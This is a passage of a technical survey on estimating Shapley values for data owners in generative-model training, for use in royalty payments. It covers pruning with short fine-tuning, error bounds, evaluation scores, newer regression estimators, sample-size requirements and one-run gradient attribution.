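Each labeller was paid to remove wrongly labelled photographs from one class, such as buses or motorcycles. The Inception Score is high when a classifier classifies each generated picture with high confidence and the pictures cover many classes. For the celebrities, Lin and colleagues sorted the generated faces into 20 clusters and measured how evenly the faces were spread across them. Only the painters resemble copyright owners, since celebrities don't usually own the photographs of them.

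The aesthetic score comes from a model that predicts how attractive people find a picture on average. Taking the 90th percentile imitates a user who generates many pictures and keeps the best. With only 50 pictures, that percentile depends mainly on the fifth or sixth best, so chance probably affects the utility noticeably.

All three utilities measure the model as a whole, whereas those in Wang and colleagues' royalty scheme measure the probability of one particular output. Lin and colleagues generated every picture from the same prompt, "a Post-Impressionist painting", so the experiment did not test requests for a named painter. Painters earned credit when their work made the best generated pictures more attractive. The painters with the highest Shapley values tended to use vibrant colours.

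Values of this kind could be used to divide a fixed annual fund, because they give each painter one share for the whole model, but they can't determine who should be paid for a particular picture. A painter whose subdued style the model imitates closely might have a low or negative value, even if many users ask for that style.

### Pruning and short fine-tuning

Full training for each coalition would mean starting from the same initial model every time and training on that coalition's pictures alone. Lin and colleagues took a shorter route:

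1. Train the model on everyone's pictures.
2. Prune it by removing the parameters closest to zero, which usually matter least.
3. Fine-tune the pruned model on everyone's pictures to restore its quality.
4. For each sampled coalition, copy the pruned model and fine-tune it briefly on that coalition's pictures.
5. Generate pictures with the result and measure the chosen property.

Pruning reduced the labellers' model from 35.7 to 19.8 million parameters and the celebrities' model from 274 to 70.9 million. The brief fine-tuning in step 4 took 1,000 steps for the labellers' model and 500 for the celebrities' model, compared with 20,000 steps of full training for each. The painters' model was Stable Diffusion with LoRA. Pruning applied only to the parameters LoRA added, reducing them from 5.1 to 2.6 million, and fine-tuning took 200 steps.

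The copies in step 4 have already learned from every contributor, including those outside the coalition, so the method relies on the model forgetting the absent contributors while it trains on the others. In the paintings experiment by Wang and colleagues, the starting model for each coalition had not yet been fine-tuned on any of the four painters.

Lin and colleagues tested the forgetting for 100 coalitions of labellers. They compared pictures from each substitute model with those from a fully retrained one using FID, a standard distance measure that is lower when two sets of pictures are more similar. The average FID was 25.5 with pruning and 43.1 without. Two techniques designed to make a model unlearn data directly did much worse, with FIDs of 101 and 186 for pruned models. Pruning thus seems to have made the labellers' substitute closer to full retraining as well as faster.

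### What the error bound assumes

Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the substitute's expected error in the measured property $F$. If the training loss is convex and smooth, and the best pruned model for coalition $S$ differs in $F$ from the best full model by at most $B$ on average, then the expected error is at most $B$ as the number of fine-tuning steps goes to infinity.

The proof assumes a convex loss and a small enough learning rate. Gradient descent then brings the loss within $d^2/(2k\alpha)$ of its minimum after $k$ steps, where $d$ is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. This gap shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, so the fine-tuned model approaches the best pruned model for the coalition. The only remaining error is the difference between the best pruned model and the best full one.

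The theorem needs a convex loss because a non-convex one can have separate minima, and a model first trained on everyone's data could end up at a different minimum from one trained on the coalition alone. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not cover the models in the experiments.

The proof also assumes that the best model is unique, which convexity alone doesn't guarantee. A convex loss can be flat in some directions at its minimum, so that many models fit the coalition's data equally well. Gradient descent doesn't move the model along these directions, so the effects of the absent contributors' data there could remain however long the fine-tuning lasted.

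A second result bounds the resulting error in the Shapley values. If the expected largest gap between the best pruned and best full models, over all coalitions, is at most $C$, the total error in the exact Shapley values is at most $2\sqrt n\,C$ in the limit. The factor of 2 appears because the positive weights in each owner's Shapley value add up to 1 and the negative weights add up to −1. For 258 painters, the bound is about $32C$, which allows an error of up to $2C$ for a typical painter. In a game where the average value is 0.035, even $C=0.02$ would allow errors larger than that average.

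Real errors are probably smaller than this worst case, since many would cancel out. But both results describe unlimited fine-tuning, while the painters' models had 200 steps. In Lin and colleagues' tests, utilities from fine-tuning generally correlated better with those from full retraining as the number of steps increased, but running time rose in proportion.

### Minutes per coalition and days in total

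The table shows the average time for one coalition, with training first and the generation of pictures second.

| Minutes per coalition | Labellers | Celebrities | Painters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 77.4 + 20.8 | 213.4 + 26.5 | 190.6 + 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning without pruning | 6.1 + 18.9 | 17.5 + 27.0 | 4.4 + 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning with pruning | 4.4 + 14.0 | 11.0 + 11.9 | 4.5 + 6.1 |
| Speed-up over full retraining | 5.3 times | 10.4 times | 18.6 times |

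For the painters, almost all of the saving came from the short fine-tuning. Pruning made little difference because most of Stable Diffusion stayed the same size. For the labellers, generating the pictures took longer than the fine-tuning, so shortening the fine-tuning further would have saved little.

With pruning and fine-tuning, each of the three studies took less than a day on eight GPUs. Full retraining would have taken 4.3, 10.4 and 17.1 days. Dividing these totals by the time per coalition gives about 500 coalitions each for the labellers and the celebrities, and about 1,000 for the painters, which matches the paper's reported numbers.

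A thousand coalitions is very few for 258 painters. Permutation sampling would have completed fewer than four orderings of the painters with that many evaluations. The regression had about four observations for each of the 257 free values it estimated.

Without the faster method, the same computing time would have covered only about 54 coalitions of painters, leaving the regression with far more unknowns than observations and no unique solution. For the celebrities, it would have covered about 48 coalitions, with 49 free values to estimate. *SurrogateSHAP*, a later paper from the same laboratory, argues that even the faster fine-tuning takes too much computation given the number of coalitions, and proposes a method that avoids training for each coalition.

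### The linear datamodeling score

Nobody knows the exact Shapley values for 258 painters, so Lin and colleagues tested their estimates by how well they predict the utilities of new coalitions. The linear datamodeling score works as follows:

1. Draw random coalitions that all contain the same fraction of the contributors, such as half.
2. Train a model from scratch for each coalition and measure its utility.
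3. Predict each utility by adding up the estimated values of the coalition's members.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and measured utilities.

A score of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated. Lin and colleagues averaged the scores over three sets of 100 coalitions. The table shows their results for coalitions with half of the contributors.

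| Linear datamodeling score | Labellers | Celebrities | Painters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, fine-tuning with pruning | 61.5% | 26.3% | 61.4% |
| Shapley values, full retraining | 70.6% | 28.6% | 52.3% |
| Leave-one-out scores | 30.7% | −1.2% | 3.7% |
| Best similarity or quality score | 11.3% | 21.7% | 24.9% |
| TRAK (gradient attribution) | 7.9% | 3.2% | −8.2% |

It is unclear which method produced the 61.4% figure for the painters. The main results attribute it to fine-tuning with pruning, but two tables in the appendix attribute it to fine-tuning without pruning and list 51.6% for the pruned models. Either figure is more than twice that of the best alternative, the average aesthetic score of each painter's own pictures. The two versions took almost the same time, so the discrepancy doesn't change the practical conclusion.

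The result for the celebrities is much weaker. Lin and colleagues say that their method also consistently beats the others for coalitions with a quarter or three quarters of the contributors, but their figures for the celebrities contradict this. With a quarter, leave-one-out scores reached 11.9% and the Shapley estimates 10.1%. With three quarters, a comparison of raw pixels reached 24.8% and the Shapley estimates 24.1%. These differences are well within the margins of error.

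Low scores may partly reflect noise in the test itself. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* shows that randomness in training pulls the correlation towards zero. If $\lambda$ is the variance from training noise divided by the variance between coalitions, and the test averages $R$ training runs per coalition, then the expected correlation is the noise-free one multiplied by

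$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

For a small image classifier, $\lambda$ was typically 3.43, so with one run per coalition even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only 0.48. For two language models, $\lambda$ was 0.19 and 0.39, and the highest possible correlations would be 0.92 and 0.85. These ratios are for individual outputs, and those for aesthetic quality or the variety of faces could be quite different. The noise lowers every method's score by the same factor, so it can't explain why one method does better than another on the same test.

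The score also measures something other than closeness to the Shapley values, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. It tests how useful a sum of individual scores is for prediction, and such a sum leaves out joint effects. In the three-owner example, the exact Shapley values can receive the worst possible score:

| Coalition | Measured utility | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
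|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| A, C | 8 | 5.5 | 3 |
| B, C | 8 | 5.5 | 3 |

For coalitions of two, the Shapley values reverse the ranking and score −100%, while the leave-one-out scores reach 100%. For single owners, the results are reversed. The Shapley value averages over all coalition sizes, so it may not be the best predictor at any one size. A high score is good evidence that the values carry information about the contributors, but does not show that they are accurate enough to base payments on.

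The same experiments included Banzhaf values from full retraining, with the same number of coalitions. They scored 37.1% for the labellers, 6.8% for the celebrities and 16.2% for the painters, well below the Shapley values in each case. Exact Banzhaf values give the best unweighted additive fit over all coalitions, so they should do well on coalitions of half the contributors. The low scores are therefore probably due to sampling error, which suggests that 500 or 1,000 coalitions were too few to estimate Banzhaf values well.

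### Removing the top contributors

Lin and colleagues also removed the 40% of contributors with the highest values and retrained the model. If the values are right, the measured property should fall more than it does after removing contributors selected by another method.

| Change after removing the top 40% | Labellers | Celebrities | Painters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by Shapley estimates | −23.2% | −7.8% | −1.9% |
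| Chosen by the best alternative tested | −17.3% | −6.6% | −1.3% |

The Shapley estimates did best in all three cases, but their advantage was substantial only for the labellers. Removing 103 of the 258 painters, chosen by Shapley estimate, lowered the aesthetic measure by less than 2%, and choosing them by the average aesthetic score of their own pictures lowered it nearly as much. Most painters apparently made little difference to this measure, so it would be a weak basis for paying them different amounts.

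When Lin and colleagues instead kept only the top 60%, the measured property rose by 17% for the labellers and 20% for the celebrities. The best alternatives raised it by 9.5% and 8.9%. On these measures, the lowest-ranked contributors together made the models worse. Under the royalty rule, any of them with a negative value would receive nothing, although a negative value might only mean that their photographs were hard for a classifier to recognise or showed a common type of face.

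### Errors that more coalitions cannot remove

Estimates from fine-tuned models contain two kinds of error. Let $\tilde v$ be the utility measured on the substitute models and $\tilde\phi$ its exact Shapley values. Then

$$\hat\phi-\phi=(\hat\phi-\tilde\phi)+(\tilde\phi-\phi).$$

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as the developer evaluates more coalitions. The second is the substitute's error, which does not change with the number of coalitions evaluated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise notes that, in explaining predictions, KernelSHAP is only as correct as the function that supplies its utilities. The stopping rule measures only the first part, so the estimates can converge to the wrong values.

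The labellers' results show error both from sampling too few coalitions and from using a substitute for full retraining. With 100 coalitions, the estimates from pruned models had a linear datamodeling score of −5.4%, while those from full retraining had 48.8%. With 500, the scores were 61.5% and 70.6%. Fine-tuning without pruning reached only 39.6% with 500 coalitions, less than full retraining reached with 100, so using a poor substitute did more harm than using a small sample. But 500 pruned models took no longer than about 94 full retrainings, so the pruned models gave better estimates for the same amount of computation.

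Incomplete forgetting can distort payments without affecting these scores. Suppose each substitute model keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the advantage that the full model has over one trained only on the coalition. For every coalition except the empty one, its utility is then

$$\tilde v(S)=(1-\rho)\,v(S)+\rho\,v(N).$$

By the linearity and symmetry axioms, the Shapley values become

$$\tilde\phi_i=(1-\rho)\,\phi_i+\rho\,\frac{v(N)}{n}.$$

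Everyone's value moves towards an equal share. In the three-owner example with $\rho=1/2$, the values change from 3.5, 3.5 and 2 to 3.25, 3.25 and 2.5, and C's royalty share rises from 22% to 28%. Among 258 painters, one whose work adds nothing would receive half the average payment, and one whose value is ten times the average would receive 5.5 times the average payment.

The linear datamodeling score can't detect this distortion. All its test coalitions have the same size, so the equal-share term adds the same amount to every prediction and leaves the ranking unchanged. The correlations between fine-tuned and fully retrained utilities can't detect it either, because they ignore constant shifts and changes of scale. A developer who wants to use the values for payment would have to compare the actual utilities of some fully retrained coalitions with those of their fine-tuned substitutes.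 Lin and colleagues already retrained 100 coalitions for their correlation tests, so this comparison would need no further training.

Incomplete forgetting would probably matter more if the developer used the same models to credit individual pictures. After incomplete forgetting, a model may produce pictures of the same average quality as one trained without the painter's work. But if it can still imitate the painter's style, it will give a high probability to pictures in that style, even when it represents a coalition without the painter. The painter's marginal contributions to those pictures would then be too small, and the painter would be underpaid for the outputs that depend most on their work.

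## Newer regression estimators and a comparison at equal budgets

KernelSHAP draws coalitions by a rule and fits a formula to their utilities. Papers from 2024 to 2026 have changed both the rule and the formula, and several prove how many evaluations are enough. In most of their tests, the estimators explain a finished model's predictions, so each evaluation reruns the model on altered input and takes very little time. Two of the papers also retrain a model for every coalition, as a developer paying copyright owners would have to.

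### Drawing every coalition size equally often

KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their regression weights. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call this choice heuristic and replace it with a standard tool from statistics. The leverage score of an observation measures how strongly it can pull a regression towards itself. For a coalition $S$, they prove that the score is

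$$\ell(S)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}}.$$

The score is this simple because a factor of $s(n-s)$ cancels. The regression weight of a coalition of size $s$ is proportional to $1/\left(\binom ns s(n-s)\right)$. Since the total of all the values is fixed, a coalition is informative only to the extent that it includes some owners and excludes others, and that extent is proportional to $s(n-s)$. The product of the two is proportional to $1/\binom ns$.

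There are $\binom ns$ coalitions of size $s$, so their scores add up to 1 for every size. The developer can therefore pick a size from 1 to $n-1$, all equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. With 258 owners, each size has a 1 in 257 chance of being picked, whereas the original rule strongly favours very small and very large coalitions. The regression compensates by weighting each draw in proportion to $1/(s(n-s))$.

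With on the order of $n\log(n/\delta)+n/(\eta\delta)$ evaluations, the weighted squared error of the fit is guaranteed to be at most $1+\eta$ times the smallest possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This also limits the error in the estimated Shapley values, because their total squared error is $n$ times the amount by which the fitting error exceeds its minimum.

In the three-owner example, the fit using the exact Shapley values is off by 2.5 on four of the six coalitions. With a weight of 1/6 per coalition, the smallest fitting error is 25/6, so the squared error of the estimated values is at most $3\eta\times25/6=12.5\eta$. To guarantee a total error of at most 0.5, or 0.25 when squared, $\eta$ must be at most 0.02. If the owners' data did not overlap, the smallest fitting error would be zero and the estimated values would be guaranteed to be exact.

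Musco and Witter tested the method, Leverage SHAP, by using it to explain predictions on eight data sets. Its error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library. The gain was largest with few evaluations per player or noisy utilities, both of which are likely when each evaluation is a training run.

### Adalina and the value of subtracting a constant

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, show that on the order of $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ evaluations are enough, fewer than older proofs required. Those proofs bound each owner's error separately and then add up $n$ chances of failure, which introduces a factor of $\log n$. Li and colleagues avoid this factor by bounding the length of the whole vector of errors at once. They also show that the best probability of choosing size $s$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(n-s)}$, the geometric mean of KernelSHAP's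 original rule and equal probabilities.

If $q_s$ is the probability of drawing size $s$, each sampled coalition adds $(v(S)-\gamma)/(q_s s)$ to each member's estimate and subtracts $(v(S)-\gamma)/(q_s(n-s))$ from every other owner's. The method averages these amounts over all draws, then adds $v(N)/n$ for each owner. Any constant $\gamma$ gives the right answer on average, but a good choice greatly reduces the variance. Adalina sets $\gamma$ to the average utility of the sampled coalitions.

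Suppose the first draw in the three-owner example is A alone. With $\gamma=0$, the estimates are 15, −3 and −3. With $\gamma=6.17$, the average utility of the six possible coalitions, the estimates are 2.7, 3.2 and 3.2. The expected squared error of a single draw falls from 251.5 to 23.3, so the developer needs about a tenth as many draws for the same accuracy.

Adalina also needs only enough memory for a few lists of $n$ numbers. That is useful when the players are thousands of input features, but irrelevant to a developer who has 258 owners to credit and needs an expensive training run for each coalition.

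Li and colleagues explained the predictions of tree-based models on twelve data sets with 32 to 3,072 features. They allowed 1,000 evaluations per feature on nine of the sets, 100 on two and 20 on the largest. Adalina did consistently well for other semivalues, but an unbiased version of KernelSHAP could be significantly more accurate for the Shapley value. That version subtracts an amount proportional to coalition size instead of a constant. Utility usually grows with the amount of training data, so the same adjustment would probably help with royalties. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting any function of coalition size does not change the expected values.

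### PolySHAP fits the interactions

KernelSHAP fits one number for each owner and treats everything else as error. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) also fits numbers for pairs or larger groups of owners, which count only when the whole group is present. After the fit, it splits each group's number equally among its members, just as the Shapley value divides a group's term.

The number of unknown terms grows quickly with the number of owners. For 20 owners, a fit with pairs has 210 terms and a fit with triples has 1,350. For 258 owners, the counts are 33,411 and nearly 2.9 million. A fit needs at least about as many evaluations as terms, so PolySHAP also lets the user include only some of the groups.

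Fumagalli and colleagues prove that if the developer draws every coalition together with its complement, ordinary KernelSHAP gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as the regression with pair terms, whenever the sample is large enough to determine both. This holds for every utility function, including those with interactions among three or more owners. It extends the result of Mayer and Wüthrich, who had shown that this paired sampling is exact when owners interact only in pairs.

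A short calculation shows why pairs disappear. Let $z_i$ be 1 if owner $i$ is in the coalition and 0 otherwise. A pair's term counts in the coalition if $z_iz_j=1$, and in the complement if $(1-z_i)(1-z_j)=1$. The difference between the two is

$$z_iz_j-(1-z_i)(1-z_j)=z_i+z_j-1,$$

which is a sum of separate effects for $i$ and $j$. An additive regression can therefore account for it perfectly.

Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement doesn't help every estimator. In the three-owner example, pairing makes KernelSHAP exact but raises the variance per evaluation of the unbiased estimator behind Adalina from 23.3 to 30. Li and colleagues give a condition for when pairing reduces that estimator's error, and they confirmed in experiments that it can also increase it.

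The PolySHAP experiments used 15 games based on explaining predictions, with 8 to 101 players and at most 20,000 evaluations. With paired sampling, adding interaction terms for triples of players gave the best results on several games with up to 30 players. With 60 or more players, the budget allowed only a few triples and the improvements were modest. None of these games had training noise, which could make hundreds of small interaction terms much harder to estimate.

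### First-order efficiency

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many of these estimators have the same basic form. Each relies, openly or implicitly, on a surrogate $h$, a simple function that approximates the utility and whose Shapley values are easy to compute. The developer corrects the surrogate's values using the sampled coalitions:

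$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(h)+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T g_i(S_t)\left[v(S_t)-h(S_t)\right].$$

Here $g_i(S)$ is the coefficient of $v(S)$ in owner $i$'s Shapley value, divided by the probability of drawing $S$. The mean squared error is the variance of the terms in the sum, summed over the owners and divided by $T$. For a given $T$, it depends only on the surrogate's errors in predicting $v(S)$ and on how the developer draws coalitions.

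This explains why Covert and Lee's unbiased KernelSHAP did so much worse than the original. The unbiased version has $h=0$, so the full size of the utilities contributes to the error. The original behaves approximately as if $h$ were the best additive fit.

Liu and colleagues prove that the approximation is reliable when the number of evaluations is of order $n(\log n)^4$ for KernelSHAP and $n(\log n)^2$ for Leverage SHAP. For 258 owners, these expressions equal about 245,000 and 8,000, before multiplying by unknown constants. The theory therefore does not guarantee that the formula describes the error of a study with 1,000 coalitions.

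Their estimator, EASE, chooses the surrogate and the sampling rule to minimise this variance. It uses 20% of the budget on a pilot sample to find the coalition sizes where a simple surrogate leaves the largest errors, then uses the remaining 80% to draw more coalitions of those sizes. EASE fits the surrogate on one half of the sample and applies the correction on the other, then swaps the halves, so that no surrogate is corrected with the data used to fit it.

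On artificial games with 40 players and known Shapley values, EASE had a lower error than three earlier estimators that used the same kind of surrogate. The gap between EASE and the next-best estimator shrank when single players and pairs accounted for more of the utility, because the surrogate left less to correct. With up to 160 players and fewer evaluations per player, a simple surrogate worked better than a richer one.

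### The tests that retrain models

In the test closest to crediting copyright owners, Liu and colleagues treated the 50 US states as owners of census data. For each coalition of states, they trained a model on data from 500 people per member state to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They based the utility on the model's loss on 1,000 other people from Pennsylvania. They ran the test once with logistic regression and once with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

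Every estimator had the same budget of up to 10,000 evaluations, or 200 for each of the 50 states. EASE with its simple surrogate had the lowest error over most of that range on both tests, and its lead was clearer than on three of the four tests that explained predictions. The exact values for 50 states are unknown, so error was measured against another sampled estimate, from 200,000 evaluations. That many evaluations were feasible because these models train quickly, even on the 25,000 rows of the full coalition, but they would be infeasible if each one required retraining an image generator.

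Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also retrain for every evaluation, but their players are the columns of a table instead of data owners. Their data sets had 11, 15 and 121 columns. The method samples a nominal five coalitions per column, with weights similar to leverage scores, and estimates a different semivalue that gives more weight to very small and very large coalitions. They judge a ranking by how far accuracy falls when they remove the top columns and retrain the model. The exact Shapley ranking was available in four cases and was best by this test in only one. The result supports finding influential data with scores that take less computation, but it is not evidence that those scores approximate Shapley values well enough for payment.

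### Sufficient evaluations on one scale

The published guarantees are hard to compare directly. Some use the utility's range and others its largest absolute value. Guarantees for permutation sampling count orders, each of which takes $n$ evaluations. Musco and Witter's $\eta$ is a percentage of a fitting error that differs from game to game, so it does not correspond to a fixed number of evaluations.

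An inequality in Li and colleagues' paper puts the other methods on the same scale. Suppose each independent draw gives an unbiased estimate of all the values, with an expected squared error of at most $\sigma^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-approximation then needs at most

$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac2\delta$$

draws. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about $1{,}476\,\sigma^2$.

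The table assumes utilities between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1/2 from all of them leaves the Shapley values unchanged and halves the largest absolute utility, which divides the requirement by four for every method except permutation sampling. Permutation sampling uses only differences between utilities, so its requirement stays the same.

| Method | Growth with $n$ | 20 owners | 258 owners |
|---|---|---|---|
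| Exact calculation | $2^n$ | 1,048,576 | 4.6 × 10⁷⁷ |
| Permutation sampling | $n^2$ | 590,000 | 98 million |
| Permutation sampling, if more data never lowers the utility | $n$ | 30,000 | 381,000 |
| Group testing with a dummy player | $n\log n$ | 106,000 | 2.3 million |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, original sampling | $n\log n$ | 50,000 | 1.2 million |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, best sampling | $n$ | 46,000 | 834,000 |
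| Adalina | $n$ | 488,000 | 8.9 million |

For permutation sampling, the older formula based on Hoeffding's inequality gives 535,000 and 123 million, so the new inequality helps only when there are many owners. Adalina's figures come from its own theorem and are high because the proof has to allow for error in estimating $\gamma$, although in practice that error quickly becomes negligible.

The third row assumes that no owner's data ever lowers the utility. The contributions in an order are then never negative and add up to at most 1, so their squares also add up to at most 1, compared with a possible $n$ when contributions can be negative. Under this assumption, permutation sampling has the best guarantee in the table, which fits its strong results in practice. But the EuroParl data violated the assumption, and random variation between training runs can also make a contribution negative.

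All of these figures are for the worst utility function in the permitted range, which for the regression methods is one where every coalition has a utility of either 0 or 1. Real utilities usually change gradually as owners join, so far fewer evaluations can give a good estimate. Lin and colleagues used about 1,000 coalitions for 258 painters. The table doesn't show whether that was enough, only that no general theorem guarantees it was.

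### When the permitted error exceeds the answer

When the whole utility is 1, a total error of 0.1 can be larger than the entire list of values, measured by its Euclidean length. If 258 owners contribute equally, each has a value of 1/258, or 0.0039, and the list has a length of $1/\sqrt{258}=0.062$. A method that reported zero for everyone would meet the guarantee without training any models. For 20 equal owners, the length is 0.22, so an error of 0.1 is still 45% of that length.

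For an error of 10% of that length, the developer would have to set $\varepsilon=0.1/\sqrt n$. The number of evaluations is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so every sampling bound in the table grows by a factor of $n$:

| Sufficient for an error of 10% of an equal split | 20 owners | 258 owners |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 11.8 million | 25 billion |
| Permutation sampling, if more data never lowers the utility | 590,000 | 98 million |
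| Unbiased KernelSHAP, best sampling | 912,000 | 215 million |

For 20 owners, the regression bound is now close to the 1.05 million evaluations that an exact calculation needs. For 258 owners, a thousand machines would take almost 25 years to run the evaluations the bound requires, at one hour each. Even then, the whole guaranteed error of 0.0062 could fall on one owner, whose value is only 0.0039. Guaranteeing a percentage error for each owner would be even harder, and Musco and Witter note that this problem is NP-hard in general.

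### How values shrink as owners multiply

Not all owners contribute equally, so the right tolerance depends on how large a particular owner's value is. In the model that Tamine and colleagues use, values typically shrink in proportion to $\log n/n$, as the section on group testing mentioned. The approximation behind this result is

$$\phi_i\approx\frac{a_i}{\bar a}\,c_i\,\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}\right).$$

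Here $a_i$ is the amount of data the owner has, $\bar a$ is the average amount, and $c_i$ measures how the utility responds when the mix of data shifts towards this owner's data. An owner who joins a coalition of $k$ average owners shifts the mix by roughly $a_i/(k\bar a)$. Averaging over all coalition sizes gives the sum in brackets, which grows like $\log n$.

By this formula, an owner's value falls by a factor of about 7.5 when the number of owners rises from 20 to 258, so the absolute error must fall by the same factor to keep the relative error unchanged. If the variance of each draw stayed the same, this would take about 56 times as many draws, and in permutation sampling each order would also be 13 times as long. Tamine and colleagues show that, under their general bound, the number of orders has to grow faster than $n^2/(\log n)^2$ for the relative error to vanish.

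The model assumes that utility depends only on the mix of data, not its total amount. This is a serious limitation for generative models, which generally improve with more data of the same kind. The assumption also means that $c_i$, weighted by the amount of data, averages zero over the population. At this level of approximation, owners whose data improves the mix have positive values and others have negative ones, except that an owner with perfectly typical data has a value too small for the formula to capture.

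Tamine and colleagues checked the formula on synthetic data with up to 3,500 owners and a utility that needed no training. Permutation sampling and two methods that average over coalition sizes all came closer to the formula as the number of owners grew. For the two averaging methods, the relative gap shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\log n$, so halving the gap at 258 owners would take about 66,000 owners. The formula is therefore better suited to planning a budget than to calculating payments.

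### What 100, 1,000 or 10,000 evaluations can support

The next table gives the total error as a percentage of the length of an equal split. The guaranteed figures are for unbiased KernelSHAP with the best sampling. The expected figures are for the same sampling, on the assumption that a good surrogate leaves a typical error of 0.02 per coalition, including training noise. They exclude the evaluations needed to fit the surrogate. The 0.02 is illustrative, and doubling it would double the expected errors.

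| Evaluations | Exact values possible for | Guaranteed, 20 owners | Guaranteed, 258 owners | Expected, 20 owners | Expected, 258 owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 owners | 955% | 14,700% | 10% | 153% |
| 1,000 | 9 owners | 302% | 4,600% | 3% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 13 owners | 95% | 1,470% | 1% | 15% |

With 100 evaluations, a developer can compute exact shares for up to six owners by training a model on every coalition. For 20 owners, paired KernelSHAP could give exact values if the owners interact only in pairs, but the developer would have to check that assumption. Such a small sample can be unreliable. Lin and colleagues' estimates for 20 labellers, based on 100 pruned models, could not predict the utilities of new coalitions. For 258 owners, 100 evaluations are too few for the regression to have a unique solution.

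A budget of 1,000 allows a usable regression for 258 owners, as the painters' study showed, but individual payments would still be very uncertain, so the developer should at least calculate error bars. Mayer and Wüthrich found that their formula for KernelSHAP's standard errors was accurate from 256 draws. But their test had only four players, and so only 14 coalitions to draw from, so it provides little evidence on whether 1,000 draws are enough for error bars on 258 owners.

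With 10,000 evaluations and 20 owners, a fit with triples has about seven observations per term, and the developer can compare its results with those of simpler fits. The 50-state tests used the same maximum budget, which gave them 200 evaluations per owner, but 258 owners would get only 39 each. With so few evaluations, the developer can more easily defend payments to groups of owners or to a few large owners than a separate payment to each small owner, because independent errors partly cancel within a group and are smaller relative to a large value.

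## Avoiding retraining: values from one training run

The methods described so far all need a separate model for each coalition they evaluate, even if that model is only a briefly fine-tuned copy. In-Run Data Shapley, from *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025), uses only the model the developer is already training. It divides the credit for each training step among the examples used in that step, then adds up the credit over the whole run. In the paper's tests, this lengthened training by only about 8%. But the values measure something different from those based on retraining, and the developer must know before training starts which outputs to credit.

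### Each training step as a small game

A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss for each one. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model predicts an example, and the gradient $\nabla\ell$ lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The program then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss:

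$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla\ell(w_t,z).$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of parameters before step $t$, $B_t$ is the batch, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. For text, the loss is the negative log-probability, usually averaged over the words. A fall in the loss on an output is therefore a rise in its log-probability, the quantity the royalty scheme divides among owners.

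Let $x$ be the output to credit. The players at step $t$ are the examples in the batch, and a coalition's utility is how much the loss on $x$ would fall if the step used only that coalition's examples:

$$U_t(S)=\ell(w_t,x)-\ell\Big(w_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(w_t,z),\;x\Big).$$

A single step changes the parameters very little, so the loss on $x$ is close to a straight line over that distance. For a small change $d$, $\ell(w_t+d,x)\approx\ell(w_t,x)+\nabla\ell(w_t,x)\cdot d$. Substituting the step for $d$ gives

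$$U_t(S)\approx\eta_t\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(w_t,x)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z).$$

This utility is additive, so each example's Shapley value is its own term in the sum. By linearity, the values for separate steps add up:

$$\phi_z\approx\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,x)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z).$$

An example gets credit when training on it moves the parameters in a direction that makes $x$ more likely. An owner's value is the sum of the credit for all their examples. The owners' values add up to the total fall in the loss on $x$ during training, apart from approximation error.

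In this first-order approximation, an example's value does not depend on the rest of its batch, so there is no need to average over coalitions. Wang, Mittal and colleagues note that the formula matches TracIn-Ideal, an earlier gradient attribution score that its inventors thought required too much computation. The Shapley value gives that score a new interpretation, and the main practical advance is a fast way to calculate it.

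### Interactions within a batch

A second-order version also accounts for the curvature of the loss. Write $g_z$ for the gradient of example $z$, $g_x$ for that of the output, and $H_t$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on $x$. The value of $z$ at step $t$ becomes

$$\eta_t\,g_x\cdot g_z-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_z^\top H_t\sum_{j\in B_t}g_j.$$

The new term contains only products of two examples' gradients, and the Shapley value splits each pair's product equally between them.

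Suppose a model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.1 and $g_x=(3,1)$. The batch has two identical examples with gradient (2, 0) and a third with gradient (0, 2). To first order, the three examples have values 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. If $H_t$ has 5 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, their second-order values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Without its duplicate, the first example would have a second-order value of 0.5.

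The correction covers only examples in the same batch. With 16 texts per batch and hundreds of thousands in the dataset, two copies of a news article will rarely be in the same batch. They mostly affect each other across training steps, because once the model has learned from one copy, it has less to learn from the other. Both copies can still receive credit, so the method avoids the worst defect of leave-one-out scores, but the copy used first in training tends to receive more.

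### Products without stored gradients

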